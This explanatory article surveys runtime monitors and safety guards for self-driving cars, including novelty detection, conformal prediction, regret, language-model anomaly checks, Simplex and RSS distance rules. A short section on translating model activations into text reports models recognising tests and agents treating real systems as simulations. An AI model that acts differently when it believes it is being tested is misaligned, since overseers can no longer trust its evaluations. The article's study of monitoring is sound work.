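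Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful warning either. A detector that assigns 90% confidence to every object and is right about 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell the wrong detections from the right ones. The confidence also comes from the same network that made the mistake. A network with no category for a cargo bike has to divide its probability among the categories it does have, and it may give nearly all of it to one of them. Some of the wrong boxes that Kang and colleagues caught with simple rules had some of the detector's highest confidence scores.

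Low confidence in a forecast can be hard to interpret, because even the best possible forecast is uncertain when nothing visible shows which way a car will turn. Engineers call this uncertainty *aleatoric*. It comes from chance or human choice, and more training data won't remove it. Uncertainty from gaps in the training is *epistemic*. A monitor that raised an alarm at every uncertain forecast would raise one at almost every junction.

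### Unfamiliar scenes

*Novelty detection* measures how far a scene is from the training data, as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Comparing raw images works badly because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel. Monitors therefore often use the network's *internal state*, the numbers it calculates between receiving an image and giving an answer. The monitor learns which combinations of these numbers are common in the training data and gives rarer combinations a higher score. If one number averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 would be four standard deviations above the average and very unusual.

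Novelty detection needs no examples of failures, so it can react to a problem that nobody has recorded before. But an unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily one that the software gets wrong:

| Scene | Interpretation is right | Interpretation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A parked van labelled "parked": no alarm | A van waiting in traffic labelled "parked": missed detection |
| Novel | A person in a dinosaur costume labelled "pedestrian": false alarm | An overturned lorry treated as open road: correct alarm |

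The waiting van looks like thousands of vans in the training data, so its novelty score is low whatever label the software gives it. The costume is unlike anything in the training data, but the software may still recognise a person from the legs and walk.

Novelty detection can also miss new scenes, because the network's internal state contains only the features it learned to extract. If the network has no feature for the angle between a tow truck and its load, a pickup towed backwards may produce nearly the same internal state as any other pickup.

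### Predictors trained on past errors

Developers can also train a second program to predict errors directly. They run the main software on labelled recordings, mark each output as right or wrong, and train the second program to predict the mark from the information available when the output was produced. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) describes several earlier versions. One used an object detector's internal state to flag images on which the detector's accuracy would be low. Another used only the vehicle's state and the number of objects detected to predict when a human would have to take over.

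Unlike a novelty score, a failure predictor can learn that some familiar scenes are risky. If the recordings include many waiting vans that the main software labelled "parked", the predictor may learn to treat that label as unreliable near traffic lights. But it has no examples of errors that don't appear in the recordings, or that the human labellers also made. It can also go out of date when the main software is retrained, because the software then makes different mistakes.

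Researchers usually compare such monitors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate (the share of failures that raise an alarm) against the false-alarm rate (the share of successes that raise one) for every alarm threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare failures are, so a monitor with a high value may still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare.

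### A region that should contain the outcome

For forecasts, *conformal prediction* can turn past errors into a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, called the coverage. A planner can then keep the car out of the whole region. The method works as follows:

1. Collect forecasts that the developers did not use in training, and measure how far each was from where the person actually went. Suppose nine forecasts had errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 metres.
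2. Choose the coverage, say 80%.
3. Multiply the coverage by the number of errors plus one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and round up if the result isn't a whole number.
4. Take the error with that rank. The eighth smallest is 1.1 metres.
5. Draw a circle with a radius of 1.1 metres around the next forecast position.

If the next forecast comes from the same conditions as the nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. The probability that it is among the eight smallest, which puts the person inside the circle, is therefore 8/10. This holds for any forecaster, however bad, because larger errors produce a larger circle. The method needs at least 19 errors to provide 95% coverage. Nine are too few because 0.95 × 10 rounds up to 10, and there is no tenth error.

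*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) places such circles around the forecast paths of pedestrians and other moving agents, and gives them to a planner. Covering a whole path is harder than covering one point. If a path has ten points and each circle has 99% coverage, the probability that at least one circle misses could be as high as 10 × 1% = 10%, so the guarantee for the whole path is 90%.

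The guarantee also holds only on average over all forecasts. Suppose 90% of pedestrians walk straight on and 10% turn into the road. A circle that contained 99% of those who walk on and only 9% of those who turn would still have 90% coverage (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90). But it would miss 91% of the pedestrians who turn into the road, and those are the ones the car most needs to avoid.

In this basic form, every forecast gets a circle of the same size, so the size doesn't show whether a particular forecast is unreliable. Developers can make the circle grow with the forecaster's stated uncertainty by dividing each past error by the spread stated at the time, then multiplying the result by the spread of the new forecast. But if the forecaster states a small spread for a forecast that is badly wrong, the circle will be too small.

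### When conditions change or people react

The calculation fails if the new errors come from different conditions. If every error in the example grew by half, the 1.1-metre circle would contain five of the nine outcomes instead of eight. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) reports that a forecaster's average error rose by more than half, from 0.37 metres to more than 0.6, when it was moved from recorded traffic to a simulator whose drivers behaved differently.

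*Adaptive conformal prediction* adjusts the region as outcomes arrive. Suppose the target is for 20% of outcomes to fall outside. After each miss, the software lowers the miss rate it uses to set the circle by 4 percentage points, which makes the circle larger. After each outcome inside the circle, it raises that rate by 1 point. Four successes balance one miss, so in the long run about one outcome in five falls outside, even if conditions keep changing. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) and *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) use this approach in planners that must avoid moving agents.

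The adaptive guarantee covers only the long-run average. After a sudden change, the circles stay too small until some forecasts have failed, and many easy forecasts can offset a cluster of misses at one dangerous junction. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) addresses unfamiliar conditions by adding a safe fallback controller. Such a design must still recognise when conditions are unfamiliar, which is the difficulty with novelty detection.

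Road users who react to the car cause a further problem. Suppose the past errors come from a car that always gave way at junctions. Other drivers crossed at a steady speed, so the forecasts were accurate and the circles small. If a new planner uses the small circles to pull out sooner, those drivers will brake or swerve, and the errors will grow. Recalculating the circles will change the planner's behaviour again, which will change how the drivers react. Tests on recorded traffic can't reveal this, because the people in a recording don't respond to the new car. Nakamura and colleagues point out that developers still evaluate most interactive forecasters on recordings.

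### Errors that affect the plan

A large forecast error is not always dangerous. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that the software expects to stay in its lane. The error is dangerous if that vehicle turns into the self-driving car's lane. If it turns the other way, the error is just as large, but the road ahead is clearer than expected.

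Their monitor therefore measures errors by their effect on the planner's *cost*, a number that rises as the situation gets worse, for instance when another vehicle comes too close. It samples possible futures from the forecaster, calculates the cost of each, and raises an alarm if the cost that the car then observes is higher than nearly all of them. It responds only to surprises that are worse than forecast, and it can do so before a collision.

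Farid and colleagues can set the threshold without any data on past failures. Suppose an anomaly means a cost in the worst 5% of what the forecaster predicted, and the monitor raises an alarm only if the observed cost exceeds all of 59 costs sampled from the forecast. A false alarm is then possible only if none of the 59 samples fell in the worst 5%, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The limits on false alarms and missed detections always add up to 100%, so the limit on missed detections is about 95%, which is too high to be useful.

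The researchers tested the cost-based monitor on 2,568 sets of forecasts from 260 driving scenarios, of which people had marked 3.5% as containing a harmful error. Its AUROC was 0.946, and at its best threshold it had a false-alarm rate of 8.4% and a missed-detection rate of 7.9%. A monitor that only checked how low a probability the forecaster had assigned to the other vehicles' movements had an AUROC of 0.693. When humans drove and no collisions occurred, that monitor raised an alarm on 58.5% of the forecasts, compared with 5% to 6% for the cost-based monitor.

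### Regret

*Regret* measures how much better the car could have done in hindsight. Nakamura and colleagues take what the other road users did, find the best action the car could have taken in response, and compare it with the action it took. If the car would have done the same thing with a perfect forecast, the regret is zero, no matter how wrong its actual forecast was.

The simplest version subtracts one reward from the other, where the reward is the planner's score for an action. This can make unequal mistakes look alike. In one simulated scene, the software wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would move off, and the car changed lanes and collided. In another, the car swerved more sharply than necessary at a junction. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert the reward R of each action into a probability:

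P(action) = e^R ÷ (the sum of e^R over all possible actions)

Regret is then the probability of the best action minus the probability of the action taken. If braking has a reward of 3 and changing lanes has a reward of 1, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, so a car that changed lanes has a regret of 0.76. With this version, the collision scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

The choice of measure changes which errors developers look at. Nakamura and colleagues ranked 96 simulated drives by forecast error and by regret, and took the worst 20 by each measure. Only 35% of the drives with the largest forecast errors were also among those with the highest regret. In one drive selected only for its forecast error, the software had repeatedly predicted a lane change by a vehicle too far away to matter. Nakamura and colleagues also tried the method of Farid and colleagues, which flagged every drive.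 Nakamura's team suspects that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in the training data that the predicted costs were wrong everywhere.

High-regret scenes were also better for retraining than random ones. Retraining the forecaster on the 20 scenes with the most regret reduced the collision cost in difficult test scenes from 10.8 to 3.8, while retraining on 20 random scenes reduced it only to 7.2. Retraining on all 76 available scenes reduced it to 1.2. There were only three difficult test scenes, so the exact figures don't mean much.

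Regret can't warn of a failure in advance, because calculating it requires knowing what the other road users did. But it can provide better labels for training a failure predictor, which would then learn to predict harmful errors instead of large ones. The calculation depends on the car's own record of the scene, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that errors in detection or tracking can corrupt it. If the software never detected a pedestrian, the record will show an empty road and the calculation will find no regret.

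### Does a monitor need to look inside the network?

Many failure predictors read the network's internal state, on the assumption that it contains signs of failure that don't appear in the final output. In a September 2026 audit, Advani and colleagues tested this assumption on two networks: VAD, which plans a car's path from camera images, and LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes. They counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the path a human driver took over the next three seconds, and a map as a failure if its lanes were on average more than half a metre out.

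For each network, the researchers trained one monitor on the internal state and another on information available outside the network. For planning, the outside information was the vehicle's state, the driving command (such as an instruction to turn) and the planned path. For mapping, it was the lanes the network had drawn.

| Information the monitor used | AUROC, planning | AUROC, mapping |
|---|---|---|
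| Internal state | 0.868 | 0.780 |
| Outside information | 0.924 | 0.825 |
| Both | 0.917 | 0.811 |

The internal state predicted failures, but less well than the outside information did. Adding the internal state to the outside information brought no gain distinguishable from chance. Simple novelty scores predicted planning failures little or no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526 on a slightly broader definition of failure that included collisions. They worked better for mapping, where the best reached 0.729.

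The result of the comparison depends on whether the external monitor uses all of the outside information. On the broader definition of failure, the internal monitor scored 0.844. An external monitor with only the vehicle's state and the command scored 0.753, and one with only the planned path and the command scored 0.815. A monitor with all three scored 0.900. A researcher who had tested only one of the weaker combinations would have concluded that looking inside the network was worthwhile.

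The definition of failure probably favours outside information, since it depends on the planned path and is sensitive to speed. Suppose the plan is 10% too fast and the audit checks it every half-second for three seconds. At 20 metres per second the average error is 3.5 metres, which counts as a failure, but at 5 metres per second it is under 0.9 metres, which doesn't. A monitor could therefore do well partly by noticing that the car is moving fast. Advani and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut with failures that depend on things the outside monitor had no data on:

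- For plans that passed within a metre of another road user, the internal monitor scored 0.705 and the outside monitor 0.703.
- For plans that touched the edge of the road when the human driver's path didn't, they scored 0.780 and 0.818. The two kinds of information together scored 0.802.

A monitor can also score highly by recognising that a type of manoeuvre is risky, without identifying which individual plans will be wrong. The plan's final heading was wrong much more often in turns than on straight roads, so the driving command alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.795. Among sharply curved paths, where such errors were most common, every monitor performed close to chance.

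Even the best monitor missed many failures. Under the broader definition, 31.4% of the plans were failures. When the fifth of plans with the highest risk scores was set aside, the failure rate among the remaining plans was 20.0% with the internal monitor and 17.1% with the outside one.

The audit covered only two networks and fairly small monitors, so a more elaborate monitor might still find something useful in the internal state. It also used recordings, so the plans had no effect on what happened next. The mapping measure ignored lanes that the network missed completely. Still, the results are good evidence that being able to predict failures from a network's internal state isn't enough to justify reading that state.

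### Turning internal activity into text

The case for examining a system's internal workings is stronger for language models, because their written reasoning may leave out what influenced their behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, has moved towards present-day safety work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less.

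Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a way to translate a model's *activations*, the numbers that make up its internal state, into ordinary language. One additional copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the descriptions preserved about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

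The descriptions can reveal an interpretation that the model doesn't write down. They indicated that the model had recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a standard programming set, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. That could help in cases like the Mythos 5 incidents, where it was unclear whether the model really interpreted its targets as simulations.

But the descriptions can be wrong. They usually get the general theme right but sometimes mention details that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. Anyone can check those details against the text, but nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions changed as expected. When they made tests more realistic, the descriptions showed fewer signs that the model was aware of being tested. They also tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit"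 to "mouse" by editing a description and feeding the resulting change back into the model. This worked about half the time, which suggests that the descriptions capture, imperfectly, something that affects the output. Anthropic therefore pays more attention to the descriptions' general themes than to single claims, and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

The method is also limited by the computation it needs. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this too great to run the method on every word of a long record, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments to describe each activation. In December, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

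Even a perfect translation would show only the model's own interpretation, so a monitor that relied on it could repeat the model's mistakes, as could a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.

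## Can a language model give a second opinion on the scene?

A monitor that learns from a car's driving data, or reads the driving software's internal state, probably shares some of that software's gaps. A language model is trained on text that covers far more of the world than any collection of driving recordings, so it may recognise a misleading scene even if the car has never encountered anything like it.

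### Familiar objects in misleading combinations

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from two failures of Tesla cars. In one, a truck was carrying traffic lights that weren't switched on, and the car's display showed a stream of lights passing through the car. In the other, cars braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. The object detector was arguably right both times, since the truck was carrying real traffic lights and the billboards showed stop signs. The system misunderstood what those objects meant in context, as a traffic light on a truck doesn't control traffic. Elhafsi and colleagues call such a scene a *semantic anomaly*, an unusual combination of individually familiar things that misleads the system as a whole.

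Most of the usual checks miss these errors because the detector is confident, the objects are common in the training data, and the camera and lidar agree about them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Scene Narration* that existing runtime safety methods work on distances and speeds. Such methods would miss the error when a car stops for a billboard on an empty motorway, because the car is keeping a safe distance from everything ahead. A written rule that traffic lights don't move would catch the truck, but programmers would have to think of a rule for every such combination.

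### Asking about each object

The monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues built examines the scene twice a second:

1. An object detector that accepts labels in ordinary words turns the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "image of a stop sign on a billboard".
2. A program inserts the list into a fixed prompt with a worked example. In the example, a pedestrian's bright green balloon is an anomaly because the car might take it for a green light.
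3. For each object, the language model answers four questions: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
4. The model then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

In a driving simulator, the monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies and raised an alarm on 22% of normal observations. The 92% makes the monitor look better than it is, because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised even one alarm while it was in view. At two observations a second, a 22% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, random alarms at that rate would catch it with probability 1 − 0.78¹⁰, which is also about 92%. A comparison with a conventional measure of how unusual the image looked is better evidence for the monitor.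 That measure had almost the same false-alarm rate, 21%, but caught only 48% of the anomalies.

### Errors in the description

Many of the monitor's mistakes began in the first step, where the object detector sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, possibly because of the simulator's lighting. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions instead, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

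The monitor was also nearly useless for detecting errors by the car's own object detector. It caught 9% of them and raised false alarms on 42% of the correct outputs. A measure of the detector's uncertainty caught 80% of the errors at a similar false-alarm rate. The language model can assess what the listed objects mean together, but it has no way to check whether the list is correct.

One remedy is a *vision-language model*, which accepts images as well as text. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, tested this on real road photographs, half of them anomalous. They also tried splitting the task into four parts: the street, signs and barriers, things that can move, and weather and light. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

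| What the model received | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A free-form description | 40% | 10% |
| The image | 62% | 16% |
| A four-part description | 92% | 38% |
| The image, with instructions to check the four parts | 94% | 38% |
| The image and a four-part description | 90% | 20% |

Access to the image improved detection, but dividing the description into four parts improved it more. Combining the image with the four-part description roughly halved the false alarms. Smaller models gained less from the combination, and some did worse.

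A language model's second opinion may not be independent, even when the model sees the image directly. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and some newer driving software is itself built on a vision-language model.

### Answers that come too late

Brusnicki and colleagues first asked more than 30 models a yes-or-no question about each of 100 photographs. Detection rates ranged from 16% to 82%, and average response times ranged from 2.6 to 29 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 36 metres in 2.6 seconds and about 400 metres in 29.

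*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) deals with the delay by splitting the work into a fast test and a slower judgement. The fast test converts the description of the scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the closest match among stored embeddings from normal operation. Suppose 95% of normal observations have a match with a similarity of at least 0.7. A new scene whose closest match scores 0.6 then triggers an alarm. On a small onboard computer, object detection and the embedding together took about 0.05 seconds.

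The alarm starts the slower stage, in which a language model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use. GPT-3.5 took about 3 seconds to decide and GPT-4 about 19. Until the model answers, the robot's planner allows only movements that keep every available fallback possible, so the robot usually slows down.

In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the landing place that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that planned a fallback only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. But the simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, much faster than either GPT model managed in the hardware test. The planner also can't guarantee that the language model's choice is right. In a separate text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and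 10% of harmless ones.

The fast test detected 95% of anomalies in simulated driving scenes with a false-alarm rate of 5%, though it was given correct object descriptions. A version that used image embeddings instead of text detected 86% at the same false-alarm rate. But when its stored images came only from other routes, the false-alarm rate rose to 57% because the test treated unfamiliar streets as anomalies.

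Another way to save time is to do the slow reasoning in advance. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, have a model list about ten kinds of danger when a robot enters a new place, such as "near human" or "high temperature". This can take more than 15 seconds. During operation, the robot only compares the embedding of each new description with those of the listed dangers, which takes about 0.01 seconds. They tried it with a walking robot in a room under construction, where a ladder was harmless but a person on a ladder was not:

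| Method | Dangers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared list, best embedding model | 82% | 2% |
| Prepared list, two other embedding models | 51% and 59% | 18% and 13% |
| Asking o3-mini on the spot | 95% | 20% |
| Asking o4-mini on the spot | 100% | 30% |
| Asking GPT-4o on the spot | 89% | 60% |

The prepared list gave far fewer false alarms, but it missed more dangers than any of the models that answered on the spot. Its success depended heavily on the embedding model, and it would probably miss a danger that doesn't resemble anything on the list.

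### Smaller and faster models

Brusnicki and colleagues obtained the best combination of speed and accuracy by training a small model, with 7 billion parameters, for this one task. A larger model labelled thousands of road photographs, people corrected many of the labels, and the small model learned from them to give a one-word verdict. It took 0.08 seconds to give a verdict and detected 91% of anomalies, with about 3% false alarms.

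The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, which may have made the task easier. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*. Their monitor was right 94% of the time after training on variations of the test scenarios, but only about 73% of the time on kinds of scenario that were new to it. Without special training, it was right 82% of the time. Such a monitor is meant to handle scenes that nobody prepared for, so the 73% figure is more relevant than the 94%.

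Compressing a model to make it faster carries a different risk. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) reduced the answer time of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 25 seconds to half a second. On video clips made for learner drivers in Britain, the faster model detected 77% of hazards but raised an alarm on 84 of 180 normal sequences. A more heavily compressed version detected only 7 of 66 hazards, although the same compression had worked about as well as a milder one on still images. This version still had the highest overall accuracy on video, 69% against 60% for the first, because most sequences were normal and it rarely raised an alarm, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have chosen it.

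None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. Those models might not be any faster, however, because a car needs either a model small enough to run on board or a fast, reliable connection to a larger one.

### Invented hazards

A language model instructed to look for problems may report some that don't exist. In experiments by Elhafsi and colleagues, the model once flagged an ordinary building beside the road because it might block the view. It also dismissed a stop sign on a billboard, on the grounds that a self-driving car should be able to obey stop signs. Both verdicts flipped when the researchers listed the same objects in a different order. A model can also persist in a wrong interpretation, as did the software agents that treated real systems as simulated.

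Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, looked for similar errors in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia that writes a short reason for each plan. They judged 50 of 150 reasons unreliable, and 43 of these included claims about the scene that the images didn't support. One reason described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. When the reasons were sound, comparing them with the plans helped identify unsafe plans. Of the 26 plans that didn't match their reasons, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did match. But people had to sort the sound reasons from the unsound ones by hand, which isn't possible in a moving car.

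A language model can correctly judge that a scene is confusing even when the system interprets it correctly. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested their monitor on a robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls while a similar-looking object lay nearby. The language model's judgements about which objects might mislead the robot mostly matched people's. But it raised an alarm in 83% of the attempts that failed and 90% of those that succeeded, so its alarms did not help predict failure.

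In a monitor by Adejumo and colleagues, a vision-language model determines from a short video clip whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this with how the car actually moves a moment later. It raises an alarm if the car brakes for a stop sign on a billboard, but not if the car drives past it. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor detected 77% of the wrong actions, with 12% false alarms. A model that assessed the video in one step detected 54%, with 7% false alarms. A closely related version of the monitor had a median delay of 47 seconds, so for now the method is suited to reviewing recordings, not to stopping a car.

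### Is an alarm always a reason for caution?

The usual answer to these objections is to let the language model trigger only a cautious response and never steer the car. Runwal and colleagues' monitor, for example, runs beside the driving software and hands control to a separate fail-safe system when it detects an anomaly. They wanted it to detect at least 90% of hazards and at least 80% of its alarms to be genuine, but on video only 38% were. They warn against using the monitor as the only safety layer until it meets the detection target.

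They also suggest waiting for several alarms in a row. If errors in successive sequences were independent, requiring three alarms would reduce the false-alarm rate from 47% to 0.47³, or about 10%, but it would also reduce the detection rate from 77% to 0.77³, or about 46%. In practice, successive sequences overlap, so the same errors tend to recur and both rates would probably fall less.

A cautious response can do harm too. Li and colleagues added a monitor to a driving model in a simulator and found that the car drove worse. The monitor never detected the conflict it was designed to find, but its limits on the car's controls cut evasive manoeuvres short. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, likewise concludes that developers should evaluate a monitor along with the interventions it triggers.

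Caution, such as stopping the car, is also the wrong response to some semantic anomalies. In simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, the misleading signs and lights made the car stop in dangerous places, such as the middle of a junction or a motorway. A monitor that recognised the billboard and stopped the car would cause the failure it was meant to prevent. The car needs to ignore the sign and keep driving, which means acting on the language model's interpretation instead of its own.

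Caution would help more when the car fails to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road that it has mistaken for debris. The monitor that Adejumo and colleagues built was much worse at detecting these cases. The version with the 47-second delay detected 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to an unusual-looking real hazard.

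## Can a simple guard prevent harm from a wrong interpretation that goes undetected?

A *guard* limits the harm an error can do, whereas a monitor is meant to detect the error. The guard overrides or restricts a dangerous action, whatever the reason for it. A car heading for a solid object with only just enough room left to stop should brake, whether its software has labelled the object a bicycle or a plastic bag or has missed it altogether. The guard's task is much narrower than the driving software's, so the guard can be much simpler, and engineers can test simple software far more thoroughly or even prove it correct.

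### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes it as two controllers running side by side. One is complex and performs well, but nobody can prove that it is always safe. The other is simple, conservative and carefully verified. The designers define a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, and within it a smaller *recovery region* of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller controls the system until it reaches the edge of the recovery region, and then the simple one takes over.

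Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. With the wall 50 metres away, the car is inside the recovery region. At 30 metres it is outside, because the simple controller can no longer stop it in time. The system has to switch to the simple controller by the time the wall is 40 metres away, or slightly earlier to allow for delays. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the simpler control laws of the older 747.

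### A safe following distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017, sets limits of this kind for traffic. It turns five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind", into mathematics. No car can rule out every collision, because it can't stop other drivers from running into it, so RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes one. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the minimum safe distance behind another car as:

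d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. (If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared.

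- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second.
- It then needs 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres.

The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Whenever the gap is shorter than this, the rear car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. A car that always does this will never hit the one in front if the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rules.

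The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the values in the formula. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance grows to 61.5 metres. A designer who allowed for any level of braking would have to assume the front car could stop instantly, and stay 81.5 metres behind it. Mobileye's engineers argue that regulators should set the values.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision when the rear car has better brakes, because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and both start braking at once. They stop in 56.25 and 50 metres, so the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres. But after 2.5 seconds the rear car would have gained 12.5 metres on the front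 car, so they would already have collided. Koopman and his co-authors added a term that covers such cases.

They also point out that brakes are much weaker on an icy hill than on a dry, level road. In the first example, halving the rear car's braking raises the safe distance from 56.5 to 117 metres. Values that are safe everywhere would make the car too cautious for anyone to want, so they propose dividing the operational design domain into small parts, or *micro-ODDs*, each with its own values and proof. The car then has to recognise which part it is in.

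### The guard needs a world model too

The formula takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that traditional safety monitors often assume that these estimates are reliable. Simplex has the same weakness, because in its standard form both controllers get their inputs from the same perception software. If that software misses the wall, the car appears to be well inside the recovery region and the simple controller never takes over.

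A position error alone can disable the guard. RSS also has a minimum sideways distance, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short. If the software places a stopped car one lane too far to the left, RSS may treat the situation as safe however close the car is.

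Some of the RSS rules also depend on how the software interprets the scene. When a car has a green light and a pedestrian is waiting at a red one, RSS lets the car drive as if the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the software has mistaken the colour of the car's light, the guard can still allow the car to drive into the crossing, even when every distance is correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways out. Designers can find a way to assure the main world model, or they can base the guard on a different model that is simple enough to assure. Jackson and colleagues considered the second option and concluded that a guard with its own simplified perception can't have three desirable properties at once:

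- It should be *verifiable*, meaning small enough to prove correct or test exhaustively.
- It should be *tolerant*, meaning that it intervenes only when necessary.
- It should be *sensitive*, meaning that it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions.

Suppose a guard brakes when more than 10% of the lidar points ahead are closer than the stopping distance. It will miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. If the threshold is much lower, it will brake for snowflakes. A filter that tells snow from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it would make the guard harder to verify. Jackson and colleagues accept that a guard that misses obstacles, brakes needlessly or is hard to verify can still be useful, but not that it can ensure safety by itself.

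### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, is simple because it does very little. It needs only a basic sensor, such as radar, and a model of how the car brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance is feasible for it within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. When they wrote in 2024, the United States was due to require it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029.

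The system offers no protection outside those conditions, and even within them it may brake too late to prevent a collision. But its designers do know which hazard it is meant to address. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that designers of a general-purpose language model don't know where people will use it, so they can't anticipate the specific hazards. A guard is easier to design for one particular task.

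### Checking only that something is there

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) limits the guard's perception to detecting whether an obstacle exists. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know which parts of the road are occupied but not what occupies them. The guard therefore uses no labels and no machine learning. It examines the lidar points in each direction, starting with the nearest. On a flat road, successive points lie at about the same height, but on an obstacle, height rises sharply from one point to the next. If the slope between points changes by more than 10 degrees, the guard marks an obstacle.

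The guard then checks whether the main system has also detected something there. If it hasn't, and the car could hit the obstacle within the time it needs to stop, the guard applies the brakes.

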